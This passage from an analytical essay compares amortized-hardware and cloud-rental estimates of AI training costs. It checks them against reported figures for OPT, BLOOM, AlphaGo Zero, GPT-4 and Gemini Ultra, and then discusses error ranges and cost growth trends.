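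Cottier and colleagues didn't intend the rental estimate as an upper bound, so it can fall below the reported cost. They used three-year committed prices by default, and an upper bound would need the on-demand price. If Google's 2022 discounts of 37% to 65% applied to OPT's chips, the on-demand cost would have been between $2.4 million and $4.3 million, above the reported $1.98 million. This range is only a rough guide, because Meta used Microsoft's cloud.

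Using a cheaper provider's rate would have made the rental estimate much less accurate. *Lessons from OPT logbook* uses Lambda's rate of $1.10 per chip-hour and estimates that the run cost $892,000, less than half of the reported cost.

### Which hours did Meta pay for?

The 793.5 hours are about 33 days. *LLaMA* (2023), a later paper from Meta, gives 34 days for the run, based on the same logs. But the run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. According to *OPT 175B*, the cluster was training for only 52% to 59% of the time, depending on whether the run is counted as 63 days or 56.

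Failures caused much of the lost time. Zhang and colleagues report that over two months they restarted training manually at least 35 times and removed more than 100 servers. For each restart, they paused the run, tested the machines and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They also went back to earlier copies when training became unstable.

If Meta paid $2,500 for every hour from the start of the run to its end, the run cost $3.4 million over 56 days or $3.8 million over 63. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, Meta's team had 1,024 GPUs for three months. At the same rate, those three months would have cost about $5.5 million, including experiments. None of these sources gives the terms of Meta's contract with Microsoft, so the reported cost is uncertain by a factor of about two.

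Both checks start from known chip-hours, so they test the price per hour but not the peak throughput or utilization. OPT allows a test of those as well. The model has 175 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues planned its training over 300 billion tokens, the same as for GPT-3. That is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35% of the A100's peak of 312 TFLOP/s:

3.15 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 3,600 seconds) = 801,000 chip-hours

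This is within 2% of the 787,000 productive hours in the log, so an analyst who knew only the model's size, its training tokens and the type of chip could have estimated them accurately. Over the full 56 to 63 days, however, utilization was 19% to 21%, close to the 18% that Reflection AI reported for Beam after restarts. Cottier's 35% therefore works for OPT only if the cost excludes the hours lost to failures.

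The amortized estimate was closer to the reported cost for BLOOM, and the rental estimate was closer for OPT, as one would expect, since BigScience trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer and Meta trained OPT on a commercial cloud. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but they support choosing the method based on who owned the hardware.

### AlphaGo Zero and the $35 million

The gap is far larger for AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. In his 2023 report for Epoch AI, Cottier estimated its training cost at $1.5 million from the price-performance trend for all GPUs. A 2017 article in Wired gave a figure of up to $35 million, which it attributed to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

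Cottier read the $35 million as the price of buying the hardware, while his $1.5 million is the amortized cost of one training run. Assuming the hardware is replaced after two years, using $35 million of it for 31 days costs $1.5 million, so both figures could be right if training took about a month. The median training time in the 2024 dataset is about 33 days.

Cottier still thought his estimate was too low and the true cost was at least half of the $35 million. He expected DeepMind to have used the chips for other work, but only for about as much computing as AlphaGo Zero needed. If the chips were used for two years, as he assumed, half their price would pay for a full year of continuous training. His argument works only if DeepMind had little other use for the chips before they became obsolete.

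A separate estimate from 2020 also came to $35 million, but it used rental prices. It multiplied the number of chips and hours by a cloud price of $6.50 an hour for a TPU, about 20 times the price of a GPU in the same calculation. Cottier thought the match with the Wired figure was probably a coincidence. He also cites Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson's estimate of $2.8 million, which offers little independent support because they used the same training compute and assumed about half as many FLOP per dollar.

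### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

OpenAI and Google don't disclose exactly what they spent on training GPT-4 and Gemini, as Meyer noted in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (2024), but analysts can still compare the amortized estimates with the rental estimates. The amortized estimates come from Cottier and colleagues, and the rental estimates come from the 2024 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index*. Its figure for GPT-4 is $78 million, which Voronoi, a site for data graphics, also reports.

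| Model | Amortized hardware and energy | Rental price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $78 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $191 million | 6.4 |

The choice of method even changes which model cost more. GPT-4 is the more expensive by amortized cost, and Gemini Ultra by rental price.

GPT-4's ratio is typical. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates that training GPT-4 took 57 million A100 chip-hours, so the two costs work out to $0.70 and $1.37 per chip-hour. At the $2.52 per chip-hour derived from OPT's log, the run would have cost $144 million.

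Gemini Ultra's ratio is high because Google makes its own chips. If the rental estimate used $1.45 per chip-hour, the 2022 price of a TPU v4 with a three-year commitment, the $191 million corresponds to 132 million chip-hours. A TPU v4 costs Google about $5,176, or $10,400 with its share of the server and network. If the chips were two years old when training began, they had lost almost half of that value, and each chip-hour cost about $0.20. That comes to $27 million for 132 million chip-hours, and electricity could account for most of the remaining $3 million.

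The rental figure is therefore a better guide to what an outside customer would have paid than to Google's own spending.

*Report on frontier model training* gives a much higher estimate for GPT-4, half a billion dollars, based mainly on what AI companies were spending and raising. For example, leaks suggested that OpenAI spent more than $400 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. Such figures are for a whole company, so they also cover experiments, other models and serving customers.

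Adding the experiments closes part of the gap. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2. On that basis, the hardware used throughout GPT-4's development cost about $90 million. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models they studied. Even with staff included, the total is well below $500 million. A figure that high makes more sense as a budget, or as part of the $800 million it cost to acquire the cluster, than as the cost of one run.

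### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Newer training runs provide few additional tests of the estimates. The best-known disclosed cost, DeepSeek's $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, is a rental-price estimate that assumes $2 per chip-hour. Comparing it with another rental-price estimate can test the number of chip-hours and the choice of price, but not whether the method accurately estimates what a developer spends.

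*Made in Hungary* (2026) has the same limitation. It calculates the costs of Hungarian language models by multiplying their chip-hours by the list price of Komondor, a public supercomputer. At €1.115 per GPU-hour, the 3,875 A100-hours for PULI Base come to €4,321. The list price is still useful for comparison. It is close to the rate of just over a dollar that BLOOM's grant implies, and less than half of what Meta paid for OPT's A100s in a commercial cloud. Public computing centres may not charge for everything that a company has to recover from its customers.

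Disclosure is patchy even among these small models. The bank OTP's 13-billion-parameter model took four months to train on 96 SambaNova chips, but its developers did not report its energy use. The publication for another model, ChatPULI, gives neither a training time nor a cost.

Beam used about 2.3 million chip-hours, calculated from information Reflection AI published. At late-2026 B200 rents of $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, these would cost $15 million to $20 million, though this is only approximate because Beam's chips are B300s. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took the same amount of compute as Beam, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek valued it at $5.3 million. Most of the difference comes from the rental market, and Reflection AI's actual cost depends on when it signed its contract.

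### How large the errors are

Cottier's 2023 interval of 0.2 to 5 times his estimate was subjective, because he chose the range for each input partly by judgement. The 2024 interval for models trained on GPUs is somewhat narrower, at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

A short calculation shows which inputs matter most. If each input could be off by some factor in either direction, and the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the factors combine like this:

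ln(combined factor) = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …]

In the 2023 estimates, the hardware price, training compute and replacement time are each uncertain by a factor of two, and utilization, which has a sixfold range, by a factor of about 2.4. The combined uncertainty is a factor of 4.5, close to the factor of five that Cottier got by sampling. Utilization contributes about 36% of the variance in the logarithm of the cost and each of the other inputs about 21%, so measuring any one input exactly would not have made the estimates precise.

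The uncertainty in the 2024 estimates is less evenly divided among the inputs. Cottier and colleagues found that their estimates were most sensitive to the price of a GPU, which they thought was accurate within a factor of two, and to the chip-hours, which they thought were accurate within a factor of three. Together, these two inputs give an uncertainty of a factor of 3.7, and the chip-hours account for more than 70% of the variance on a log scale. Publishing chip-hours therefore removes most of this uncertainty. For TPUs, the chip's price matters more because it could be off by a factor of four.

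By this standard, the amortized estimate for OPT was poor. OPT's chip-hours were known, so the error should have been about a factor of two, but the reported cost was 2.8 times the estimate, which is still within the published interval of 0.3 to 4. The error was probably larger than expected because Cottier and colleagues' range covers uncertainty about the price of owning a GPU, and Meta was renting.

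Besides having random error, estimates can be too low or too high on average. In 2023 Cottier listed reasons why his estimates might be too high, such as bulk discounts and falling GPU prices. Correcting for all of these would multiply the estimates by 0.46. Correcting for the reasons they might be too low, including cloud companies' profits, electricity and networking, would multiply them by 2.0, so the two corrections nearly cancel. He still guessed that true costs were about twice his estimates, because other people's estimates were much higher. In two later checks, the reported or inferred cost was also higher than the amortized estimate, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for BLOOM and 2.8 for OPT.

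### Why growth rates are more reliable

Rental estimates average about twice the amortized ones, but both grow at almost the same rate, as does the cost of acquiring the hardware.

| Measure of cost | Growth per year | 90% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | 2.4 times | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| Rental price | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Hardware acquisition | 2.5 times | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |

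A constant markup in rental prices doesn't affect the growth rate of estimated costs, and even a changing markup has only a small effect. If the markup had risen from 2 to 3 over eight years, rental estimates would have grown about 5% a year faster than true costs, enough to turn 2.4-fold annual growth into 2.5-fold.

The agreement between the three measures shows that the growth rate doesn't depend much on how analysts price the hardware. But all three use much of the same data on chips and training compute, so a mistake in that data would affect them all.

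The estimated growth in training costs depends much more on which models each study includes. In Cottier's 2023 report, costs grew by 0.51 OOMs per year, or 3.2-fold, across all 124 systems, but by only 0.2 OOMs per year, or 1.6-fold, among the 25 largest since late 2015. AlphaGo Zero and a related program flattened the second trend because they were so expensive for their time. The 2024 paper instead used models that were among the ten largest when they came out, and found growth of 0.38 OOMs per year.

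That choice greatly affected the forecasts. The most expensive system in Cottier's 2023 report was Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million. Extrapolating from that cost gave about $10 million for the most expensive run at the start of 2025 under the slower trend, and about $60 million under the faster one. But OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, five months before Cottier published his report, at an amortized cost later estimated at $40 million.

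The 2024 trend has held up better. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million would give about $740 million by July 2026. The headline rate in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) would give $1.3 billion. According to Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data, the cost of the most expensive run had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 by July 2026, which implies about $400 million and growth of 2.0-fold a year. That rate is at the bottom of the interval for the 2.4-fold estimate. Actual growth may have been faster, because Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, and laboratories now disclose less about the largest ones.
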